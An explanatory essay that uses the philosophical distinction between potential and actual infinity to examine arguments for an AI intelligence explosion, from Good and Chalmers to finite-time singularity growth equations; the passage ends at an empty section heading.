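# Potential and actual infinity in arguments about unbounded AI self-improvement

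## What separates a potential infinity from an actual one?

A potential infinity is a process that can always continue for another step but has completed only finitely many steps at any moment. An actual infinity is an infinite totality or quantity that exists all at once. Counting is the usual example of a potential infinity because there is always a next number, so nobody can finish. The set of all whole numbers, taken as one complete object, is an actual infinity.

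The distinction is more than two thousand years old. It bears on artificial intelligence because of a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, which *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) retells. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Each machine in such a series can have a successor, but the series may or may not add up to anything infinite. Words like "unlimited" and "unbounded" make that difference easy to miss.

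### Aristotle on cutting and counting

In the third book of the *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle concluded that no body could be actually infinite. But he also concluded that if nothing were infinite in any sense, time would have a beginning and an end, and the numbers would run out. To reconcile these conclusions, he said that the infinite exists in one sense and not in another.

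Someone can cut a stick in half, cut one of the halves in half, and keep going. Another cut is always possible if, as Aristotle assumed, matter has no smallest pieces, but the number of cuts made so far is always finite. Counting works the same way, and Aristotle derived the endlessness of number from the endlessness of halving. He wrote that in such a process each thing taken is "always finite, but always different".

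The word "potential" can mislead here, as Aristotle warned. Bronze is potentially a statue, and one day a sculptor may turn it into an actual one. No such day lies ahead for the infinite. It exists in the way a day or the Olympic games exist, one part after another, with no moment at which the whole is present. (The comparison limps a little, since the games do end.)

Aristotle also saw that an endless series of steps can have a limited total. If you take half of a stick, then half of what is left, and so on, the steps never run out, but the pieces never add up to more than the stick. If the pieces are all the same size, however small, a finite number of them will use it up. Aristotle allowed numbers to pass any number someone names, but he was stricter about physical size, because a body able to outgrow every size would have to be able to outgrow the heavens, which he thought impossible.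 Even without his cosmology, an argument that the number of steps has no limit does not show that a physical quantity has none.

### Cantor, Hilbert and the completed infinite

Most mathematicians sided with Aristotle until the nineteenth century. Linnebo and Shapiro (2019), in *Actual and Potential Infinity*, quote Leibniz, who took "infinitely many terms" to mean more terms than any specific number, and Gauss, who in 1831 protested against the use of infinite magnitude "as something completed".

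The German mathematician Georg Cantor broke with this view. According to Dauben's *Cantor's Philosophy of the Infinite*, he first defended the actual infinite in print in a monograph of 1883. In passages from it translated in *Cantor's Philosophical Writing*, he contrasted an "improper" infinite, a variable that grows beyond all bounds but stays finite, with a "proper" infinite that is as definite as any finite number. The simplest example of a proper infinite is the number ω (omega). Although there is no greatest whole number, ω is the first number after all of them, and it expresses the idea that the whole series 1, 2, 3, … exists in its natural order. Cantor later called a set "finished" if one can think of all its members as existing together without contradiction. Mathematicians can compare the sizes of such sets. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each n pairs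 off with 2n, while the points on a line outnumber both.

Cantor also argued, against Aristotle, that every potential infinity presupposes an actual one. He reasoned that a variable needs a range of values to vary over, and that the mathematics needs this range to be fixed. He may well be right about the range, but his argument gives no reason to think that a quantity moving through it ever takes an infinite value. A physicist can let temperature stand for any positive number without believing that anything is infinitely hot.

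Resistance to completed infinities continued for a time. *Predicativism as a form of potentialism* records that Henri Poincaré blamed belief in them for the paradoxes of early set theory. Even Cantor held that some collections can never be finished. If all the ordinal numbers (the numbers that continue the series through ω and beyond) formed a finished set, that set would have an ordinal number greater than every ordinal number, including itself. But under the axioms now standard in mathematics, infinite sets exist, and Linnebo and Shapiro consider Cantor's outlook dominant.

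In *On the infinite*, a 1925 lecture, Hilbert (1926) defended Cantor's "paradise" as mathematics but denied that nature contains anything like it. Matter had turned out to consist of atoms, electricity of electrons, and energy of quanta, so a real stick cannot be cut endlessly. Einstein had also shown that a finite universe is possible. Hilbert argued that finding more space beyond any region proves only that space has no edge, not that it is infinite. The surface of a globe has no edge either, and its area is finite. Hilbert's conclusion that the infinite is "nowhere to be found in reality" went further than this evidence. The physics of 1925 allowed a finite universe without establishing one, and cosmologists still do not know whether space is finite.

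Someone can question an infinity in a forecast without rejecting Cantor's mathematics. Cantor distinguished two ways a number can be real. It has "immanent" reality if it has a definite place in our thinking, and "transient" reality if something in nature corresponds to it. He held that mathematicians need to consider only the immanent kind. Forecasters make claims about machines, so it matters to them which infinities a physical process could contain and which ones a forecast may assume.

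### Possible one by one, or possible together

Some philosophers doubt that "potentially infinite" means anything. Karl-Georg Niebergall, whose objection Linnebo and Shapiro discuss, argues that a collection is either finite or infinite and that nothing fits in between. Their answer is to treat potential infinity as a claim about what is possible, and to write it in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. The sign □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly"; ∀ means "for every" and ∃ "there is". With SUCC(m, n) for "n is the next number after m", Aristotle's position has two parts:

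- □∀m ◇∃n SUCC(m, n): necessarily, any number there is could have a next one.
- ¬◇∀m ∃n SUCC(m, n): there could not be a situation in which every number already has its next one.

A believer in actual infinity asserts ∀m ∃n SUCC(m, n). On this view, every number has a successor, and all the numbers exist together.

A small model shows that Aristotle's two claims are consistent. Suppose numbers come into existence in stages and stay in existence. One stage contains 0, the next 0 and 1, the next 0, 1 and 2. At the stage that ends with 7, the number 7 has no successor yet, so not every number has one at that stage. The next stage adds 8, which then has no successor. Every stage is finite and allows a larger one, so no stage contains all the numbers.

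But the second claim does not follow from the first, and neither does its opposite. Linnebo and Shapiro point out that some philosophers of set theory accept that numbers come into being one after another but think this process could be completed. In their view, only the process of forming sets could never be. Someone who thinks that an endless process will one day be complete, or that it cannot be, therefore needs a further premise.

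In the philosopher Jonathan Lear's reading of Aristotle, the possibility of cutting a stick again depends on the stick rather than the cutter. Any human cutter eventually dies and the cutting stops, but there are still cuts that someone could have made. Similarly, if a research programme stops for lack of money, that doesn't prove it had run out of improvements.

Linnebo and Shapiro hold that the difference between a potential and an actual infinity is as real as the possibility in question, and so not merely a way of talking. They also prove that basic arithmetic works the same on both views. If one reads "there is a number" as "there could be a number", and "every number" as "every number there could ever be", exactly the same inferences hold. How real the possibility is remains a subtle matter for numbers, but a machine that a laboratory could build next year is plainly different from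 one that is running now.

### The order of "every" and "there is"

The same gap appears when the steps are levels on a scale. Let A(t) be a capability measure, meaning whatever number a model uses to stand for how capable or how efficient an AI system is at time t, and let c be any finite level. Compare:

- ∀c ∃t A(t) > c: for every level there is a time when it has been passed.
- ∃t ∀c A(t) > c: there is a time when every level has been passed.

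Only the order has changed. In the first statement each level may have its own time, while in the second a single time must work for all levels. Suppose A(t) = t, with t in years. The measure passes level 50 just after year 50 and level 1,000,000 just after year 1,000,000, so the first statement is true. The second is false, because at year 50 the measure has not passed 51, and the same problem arises in every other year. No quantity that is finite at every moment can make the second statement true, however fast it grows.

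The second statement implies the first, but inferring the second from the first is a well-known fallacy. Everybody has a mother, for example, but that doesn't mean one person is everybody's mother. Aristotle identified a version of this fallacy in a passage on divisibility that Linnebo and Shapiro quote. He observed that a line can be cut at any point one chooses, but it does not follow that it can be cut at every point at once, which would leave nothing.

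In calculus, a quantity can tend to infinity without ever reaching an infinite value, though the notation can suggest otherwise. The statement "A(t) → ∞ as t → ∞" means that for every finite level c there is a finite time T after which A(t) stays above c. Similarly, the equation 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 means that, for any margin of error, the running total eventually comes within that margin of 1 and stays there. After ten terms it is 1023/1024, less than a thousandth short. Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms, and whether anything could carry out infinitely many actions in a finite time (a "supertask") is a separate question about the world. Hilbert credited the analyst Karl Weierstrass with reducing talk about the infinitely large and small to relations between finite magnitudes.

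Another of Hilbert's examples applies well to forecasting. Euclid's method shows that for any prime p there is another prime from p + 1 to p! + 1, where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. A finite search can check this. "There is a prime greater than p" is a weaker claim because it sets no limit on the search. "AI will eventually pass level c" has the same weakness, since no date would count against it, whereas "AI will pass level c by 2035" would be false if AI had not passed that level by then.

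### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build better ones. This already happens, though people are still involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks of 2026 studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators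 found most informative.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has several competing definitions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the broadest, which includes cases where humans do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". According to a note by two METR researchers, other writers require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential.

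Another dispute concerns the word "self". Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. AIs that replace human researchers and build a new model would not qualify. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the replacement of human researchers "easy" RSI and the rewriting of oneself "hard" RSI. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical work, requires that a gain make the system better at producing later gains; repeated optimisation is not enough.

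These definitions specify who does the work, what the AI changes, or how strong the feedback is, but not whether capability has a limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress in a fully automated laboratory could slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last. They avoid "RSI" as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They define "intelligence explosion" much more strongly, to mean that AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time".

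### Four things "unbounded" can mean

A claim that self-improvement is unbounded could mean any of the following, where each step n is a round of improvement and t is time in years.

| Meaning | Example | Values | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing for ever but below a ceiling | A(n) = 100 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) | 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75, … | A(n) < A(n + 1) < 100 for every n |
| Passing every level given endless time | A(t) = 2ᵗ | 2, 4, 8, 16, … | ∀c ∃t A(t) > c |
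| Passing every level before a fixed date | A(t) = 1/(10 − t), for t < 10 | 1 at t = 9; 10 at t = 9.9; 100 at t = 9.99 | ∃t\* ∀c ∃t < t\* A(t) > c |
| Being infinite | A(t) = t before t = 10, and ∞ from then on | 8, 9, ∞, ∞, … | ∃t ∀c A(t) > c |

A sequence of AI systems can improve forever without passing a ceiling. Mathematicians would call that sequence bounded, though in ordinary speech "every system builds a better one, for ever" describes it accurately. Aristotle's stick can likewise be halved forever, but the pieces cut off never add up to more than the whole stick. The premise that each system improves on the last therefore doesn't show that improvement is unbounded in the mathematical sense.

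A quantity that passes every level given endless time may grow extremely slowly or extremely fast. If t is measured in years, log₂ t passes 100 only after 2¹⁰⁰ years, roughly a hundred billion billion times the present age of the universe. The function 2ᵗ takes less than seven years, and 2 raised to the power 2ᵗ takes less than three. This last function grows faster than every exponential, yet its value is finite on every date. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Aghion, Jones and Jones, who call this kind of growth a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at any point in time.

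With 1/(10 − t), the measure passes level c as soon as t is later than 10 − 1/c, so year 10 is a single deadline for every level. Such a deadline is called a finite-time singularity. The measure is finite at every time before year 10. At year 10 the formula divides by zero and gives no value, so a modeller who wants the value to be infinite has to specify that separately. A measure can also become infinite without such a climb, as the last function in the table does when it jumps straight to ∞ without ever taking the value 10 or any higher finite value.

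Papers do not always make clear which kind of infinity they mean. Aghion, Jones and Jones define their "Type II" explosion as one in which infinite output "is achieved in finite time", which requires an infinite value as well as a finite deadline. Cunningham and colleagues' phrase "go to infinity" could describe either a potential or an actual infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is more explicit, using "singularity" to mean only that the model passes every finite level before the date t\*. Its author doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to reach infinity. Researchers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before then.

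## Do the main arguments for an intelligence explosion need an infinity?

The best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion conclude that machines will far exceed human intelligence. This conclusion does not require an infinity, because even a very large margin is finite. But some of the premises refer to every machine in an endless series, and a few writers describe the end of the series in terms that no finite machine could meet.

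### Good and Vinge

Good wrote that after an intelligence explosion human intelligence "would be left far behind", but the "ultraintelligent" machine that sets off the explosion already far surpasses every human by definition. The explosion adds later machines, about which he claimed little. In the abstract of his paper, he expects ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declines to guess what principles they will use. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, he left it implicit that the design step can be repeated. He also called the first such machine the last invention that people "need ever make", which sets no level of intelligence for later machines to reach.

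The word "singularity" sounds more like a claim about infinity because of its meaning in mathematics. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who introduced it into this debate, meant a failure of prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge expected machines of greater than human intelligence some time between 2005 and 2030, followed by still more intelligent ones at shorter and shorter intervals. The machines only have to get too far ahead for people to follow, and prediction will fail. Vinge also writes of an "exponential runaway", but a quantity that grows exponentially is still finite at any given date.

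Vinge also distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are humanlike but run very fast, from strongly superhuman ones, and he doubted that speed alone would ever turn the first kind into the second. A thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, might not add up to any human insight. If so, even unlimited speed would leave a fairly modest level of insight out of reach. So even if one measure will pass every level, we can't conclude anything about a second measure without an argument connecting the two.

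### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's reasoning a much more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. AI++ is a finite target, even if the comparison with the mouse is vague.

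Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. The qualification separates what a system could build from what it does build, much as Lear distinguished whether a stick could still be cut from whether the person cutting it lives to do so. Chalmers admits that this distinction is less clear when resources are limited. If a machine could design a successor but there is not enough energy to run one, one can say either that the machine had the capacity but did not use it or that it never had the capacity.

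He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will one day be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do the same.

The second premise depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as Chalmers observes, having better sex doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since programmers can usually improve the algorithm or run it for longer. The premise requires only one successful extension, from AI to AI+.

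### Induction over the machines

The endless series enters with the third premise. Chalmers numbers the machines. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that exceeds its creator by at least δ. The argument then runs:

- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- For every n above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
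- If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

The first two lines allow a proof by mathematical induction. There is an AI₁, so there will be an AI₂, so there will be an AI₃. Any whole number can be reached in a finite number of steps, so there will be an AIₙ for every n. But the proof does not yield a last machine, or a machine that comes after all the numbered ones. To get a machine at stage ω, Cantor's first number after all the whole numbers, Chalmers would need the further premise that if there is a machine at every finite stage, there is also one at stage ω. Mathematicians need a rule of this kind to extend induction beyond the whole numbers. Chalmers does not supply one, and his conclusion does not need it.

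The third line's condition is stronger than the argument requires. Read literally, it fails if people and machines ever stop building machines. Chalmers therefore allows a version in which n runs only up to some number k, such as 100, as long as k increases of δ are enough for superintelligence. Suppose AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker. Then 49 generations are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. The conclusion would still be true if the fiftieth machine turned out to be impossible to build.

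Chalmers also gives a version that replaces the single quantity called intelligence with a capacity G, such as programming ability, and another capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. G has to be self-amplifying. This means that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that if one system has δ times as much G as another, it can build a successor with at least δ times as much G as the best the other can build. If people can build a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability, that system can build one with 1.1 times its own, and so on. H has to follow G loosely, meaning that for every level of H, some level of G guarantees it.

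From this he infers that "arbitrarily high values" of G and H will appear. This is a potential infinity, since it means that for every level there is a machine that reaches it, and each machine in the series has a finite limit on what it can build. He then weakens the claim. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, G has to amplify itself only to a thousand times its starting value, which takes 73 generations at 10% per generation.

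One of Chalmers's examples does involve an infinity. It builds on Ray Solomonoff's model of accelerating computers. Each machine takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could continue without limit, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, and Chalmers says the process "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'". In the next paragraph he says that physics would prevent this, and he goes on to use "singularity" for Good's recursive process, whether or not it involves "divergence to infinity".

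### When the steps shrink

The minimum step δ is easy to overlook. Without it, Chalmers's second line would say only that every system can build a better one, and such a series may never pass a ceiling. Suppose the first machine scores 1 and each successor adds half as much as the one before it added:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

The machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, without reaching 2. The eighth machine is superintelligent if superintelligence begins at 1.99, but no machine is if it begins at 2.01.

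Equal gains eventually add up to more than any given level, just as removing equal pieces eventually uses up Aristotle's stick. Shrinking gains can do the same if they shrink slowly enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose total has no ceiling. But that total passes 10 only at the 12,367th term, and it needs about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms to pass 100. A forecast that such a series will pass every level would be true, but it wouldn't give anyone useful information.

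Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, keeps the gains from shrinking from one generation to the next. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would compound to a total increase of no more than about 21%, however many generations there were.

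He doubts that returns will fall like this. He argues that Alan Turing differed relatively little from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. But a comparison between two humans is little evidence of what happens forty generations past human level. He also concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to measures that roughly agree with intuition.

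Some levels might be out of reach even though they are finite and physically possible. Designers who improve a system a little at a time can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers thinks they could often leap to a better region they can see from a distance, but he allows that some regions might be inaccessible both by small steps and by leaps. He compares these regions in passing to the "inaccessible cardinals" of set theory, infinite numbers too large to reach from below by the usual operations, but the regions need not be infinitely far away.

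Induction also doesn't show how long AI++ will take to arrive, only that it comes after enough generations, and a generation could take a week or a century. To argue that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on speed

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) mainly asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gains by using the improvements it has already made. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron led. With k at 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi correctly predicted that the trace on the recorder would keep climbing and would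 "not level off". The team shut the reactor down twenty-eight minutes later. Fourteen doublings had made the neutron level about 16,000 times higher but still finite, although the growth process itself set no limit.

Yudkowsky then sketches three possibilities for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. An AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself might gain only log(w), and reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, the first figure is about 6.908 and the second about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.
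- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up an economy that goes on growing more or less exponentially.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1, and one system improves itself very quickly, for example by rewriting its software or acquiring much more hardware.

Exponential growth passes every level if it lasts long enough, so the combustion is mathematically unbounded. Yudkowsky still does not call it an "explosion", because speed is what distinguishes an explosion. In his scenario, the AI even runs out of easy improvements, but by then it is intelligent enough to design molecular machinery and build faster processors. He summarises Good's thesis as a process that could continue "to the point of vastly exceeding human intelligence".

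Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar focus, and he warns at the outset that it is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people file under "the singularity". He sets the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equal to optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. He argues, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on speed, that past a crossover point the system itself supplies much of the effort, so effort rises as the system improves. He also expects recalcitrance to fall, and concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

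An equation like Bostrom's can produce many kinds of growth. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, growth slows. Bostrom worries that a fast takeoff could give one system a decisive strategic advantage, which requires only a finite lead.

### Hutter's two terms

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter uses different names for the finite and infinite claims. He calls rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level an "intelligence explosion", and infinite intelligence in finite time an "intelligence singularity". He thinks that the laws of physics will probably prevent a strict singularity, but that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still produce a reasonable approximation to one.

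Hutter even questions whether intelligence can grow very far. His measure scores each agent from 0 to 1 on its expected performance across all possible environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The top score belongs to AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that would make the best possible decisions if it had infinite computing power. He writes that "at face value" this upper bound would rule out an intelligence explosion. But people may score so low that a climb towards the bound would look like an explosion to them, or a tiny lead near the top may decide every contest, as split seconds do in sport.

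He uses chess to show how an infinity can come from the choice of scale. If perfect play scores 1 and the best program at each time t before 1 scores t, the best score rises toward 1 but never exceeds it. The same programs, playing exactly as before, can also be scored by 1/(1 − score). The new score is 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

Infinite speed might not increase intelligence either. Hutter imagines a simulated society whose computers speed up so much that its endless future fits into a finite period of outside time. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down and finally stop. The speedup gives them infinite time but doesn't make them more intelligent at any point.

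### What counts as an explosion

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity": accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the moment when growth on an S-shaped curve starts to slow, and infinite progress. He defines the last as a rate of progress that goes to infinity in finite time, and says few people, if any, find it plausible. The possible exception is Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe reaches infinite information at its final moment. Sandberg notes that even in this theory, the inhabitants would experience endless time before that moment, and there would be no time after it.

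Sandberg lists infinite progress and an intelligence explosion separately. The 2026 definition by Cunningham and colleagues in effect merges them by requiring capabilities to go to infinity. The difference matters if, for example, successive AI systems climb from human level to a thousand times human level within a year and then never improve again.

| Source and term | What it requires | Does the thousandfold rise count? |
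|---|---|---|
| Good, "intelligence explosion" | Machines leave human intelligence far behind | Yes |
| Chalmers, "singularity" | Each generation creates a more intelligent one, up to far beyond human level | Yes |
| Hutter, "intelligence explosion" | Intelligence rises rapidly, far beyond human level | Yes |
| Hutter, "intelligence singularity" | Intelligence becomes infinite in finite time | No |
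| Cunningham and colleagues, "intelligence explosion" | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time | No |

The rise would probably also meet the criteria in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which require only accelerated growth in some quantity and a discontinuity in human history.

Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and object that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent it. The objection is sound on either definition of an explosion, since Good didn't argue against either obstacle. But it is much weaker against his version than against theirs, because returns that diminish enough to rule out an infinite gain may still allow a thousandfold one, which would make Good's conclusion true.

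Cunningham and colleagues do not present their definition as a forecast. They work mostly with self-sustaining acceleration, which they do not think AI has reached, and they point out that it can start and later stop. They expect that AI may improve in "growth spurts" as it speeds up some parts of research and is held up by others. So they do not contradict *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whose author doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinite outcome. But because they use "intelligence explosion" to mean that outcome, readers who apply their definition to Good or Chalmers will misread those earlier texts.

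### Is the charge of confusion fair?

Descriptions of where self-improvement ends are the best evidence for critics who say that the debate confuses two kinds of infinity. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, some writers tacitly assume that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. A mind that knew every truth, including every truth about the whole numbers, would contain an actual infinity. Induction over generations of AI cannot show that self-improvement would produce such a mind. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game if the other side started with a large enough advantage.

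Hutter comes close to this mistake. He expects competition among ever better agents to lead towards a society of AIXIs, and he proposes to learn about a singularity by proving theorems about AIXI. He does add a safeguard by saying that the real agents would only aim at being AIXIs, within the computing power they had. But something can be true of a limit and false of everything that approaches it. The running totals of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … approach 2, but none of them equals 2. Similarly, AIXI never has to decide which calculations are worth the computing time, while every agent on the way to it does. We can therefore apply a theorem about AIXI to a finite machine only if someone also shows how close the machine's behaviour comes to AIXI's.

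Chalmers also overreaches a little when he writes that his arguments give some reason to think that speed and intelligence "might be pushed to the limits of what is physically possible". Nothing in his induction points to those limits in particular. The machines whose gains halve each time level off at 2 whether physics allows 3 or 3 million. A shortage of training data, the limits of neural networks or some flaw in the first machine could stop improvement long before it reached the physical limits.

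The charge misrepresents the central claim, though. Good, Vinge, Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all argue that machines could become far more intelligent than people, and none of their arguments needs a machine beyond every finite level. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers again defined a singularity as a rapid increase to intelligence "far greater than human levels". Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity", thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes his reason: "It is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* rejects the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but still finds it credible that self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. A proof that infinite intelligence is impossible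 would not rule out those changes.

Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led people to assume a mathematical infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He also quotes growth theorists who rejected economic models on related grounds. They held that in any plausible theory, knowledge must not become infinite within a finite time or have started from nothing at a finite date in the past. Only exactly exponential growth met both conditions, so they rejected anything faster or slower. Sandberg replies that nobody has to assume a simplified model holds for all time. An equation that goes to infinity in some future year may still describe the present quite well.

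## When does a growth equation reach infinity at a finite date?

Forecasts in which AI capability goes to infinity by a fixed date usually come from a differential equation, a rule that gives the rate at which a quantity changes. The simplest one in common use is

dA/dt = kA^r

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, A measures capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is an elasticity, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in A increases that speed by about r per cent. If r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast. The equation has a finite-time singularity, a date before which A grows past every finite bound, only when r is above 1. Even then, A is finite at every moment before that date, and the equation gives it no value on the date itself.

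### Solving the equation

To solve the equation, move everything involving A to one side and everything involving time to the other, which gives A^(−r) dA = k dt. Then add up both sides, starting from the value A₀ at time 0. The right side comes to kt. If r is exactly 1, the left side comes to ln(A/A₀), so A(t) = A₀e^(kt), which is exponential growth. For any other r the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

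When r is below 1, the bracket grows steadily forever, and A is a positive power of it. With r = 0, A grows linearly, and with r = 1/2 it grows like t². Such growth eventually falls behind every growing exponential, but it still passes every finite level if it lasts long enough.

When r is above 1, 1 − r is negative. The bracket now shrinks by (r−1)k every year, and because A is a negative power of it, A grows as it shrinks. The bracket reaches zero at

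t\* = 1/(k(r−1)A₀^(r−1))

As t approaches t\*, A passes every finite level.

If r is 1, every doubling of A takes equally long. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so the times for infinitely many doublings add up to a finite total, like the pieces of Aristotle's stick. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. The table compares the three cases for A₀ = 1 and k = 0.7 a year.

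| r | A(t) | A at year 7.14 | Years to a millionfold gain | Years to a gain of 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (1 + 0.14t)⁵ | 32 | 106 | about 2,840 |
| 1 | e^(0.7t) | 148 | 19.7 | 42.8 |
| 1.2 | 1/(1 − 0.14t)⁵ | no value at t\* | 6.69 | 7.12 |

### The date and the level

In the last row, t\* is 1/(0.7 × 0.2), or 7.14 years. Most of the rise comes just before then. The measure is about 2 after one year, 410 after five years and 9,500 after six, but over 300 million after seven.

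Suppose real progress follows this curve until it meets a ceiling. A ceiling at a millionfold gain would stop it about 5.4 months before t\*, and a ceiling at a ten-trillionfold gain would stop it about a week before. Raising the ceiling by a factor of ten million therefore moves the date by only about five months. A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling could still use t\* as a fair estimate of when AI would reach it. But the level AI would reach by then depends entirely on the ceiling, which can't be calculated from k, r and A₀.

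A real ceiling would probably slow growth gradually. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord suggests subtracting a damping term that is negligible at first and eventually cancels the growth. In the example, multiplying the right side of the equation by (1 − A/1,000,000) has this effect. The measure then passes 500,000 about a month later than without damping, still before year 7.14.

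The date is this insensitive to the ceiling only if r is well above 1 and the ceiling is far above the starting point. With r = 1.02 and the same k, t\* is 71 years away, but the measure passes a million after about 17 years and ten trillion after about 32. In this case the date depends heavily on the ceiling, and t\* is a poor guide to when the measure becomes very large.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which AI takes over tasks in production and research. They caution that if the feedback is only just strong enough for an explosion, output may take many decades to diverge to infinity. A very large finite gain could come much sooner. They also give a rough calculation in which full automation of software research, with a little automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks,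 and its date, like any singularity date, doesn't indicate how far growth would get before something stopped it.

### How automated research raises the exponent

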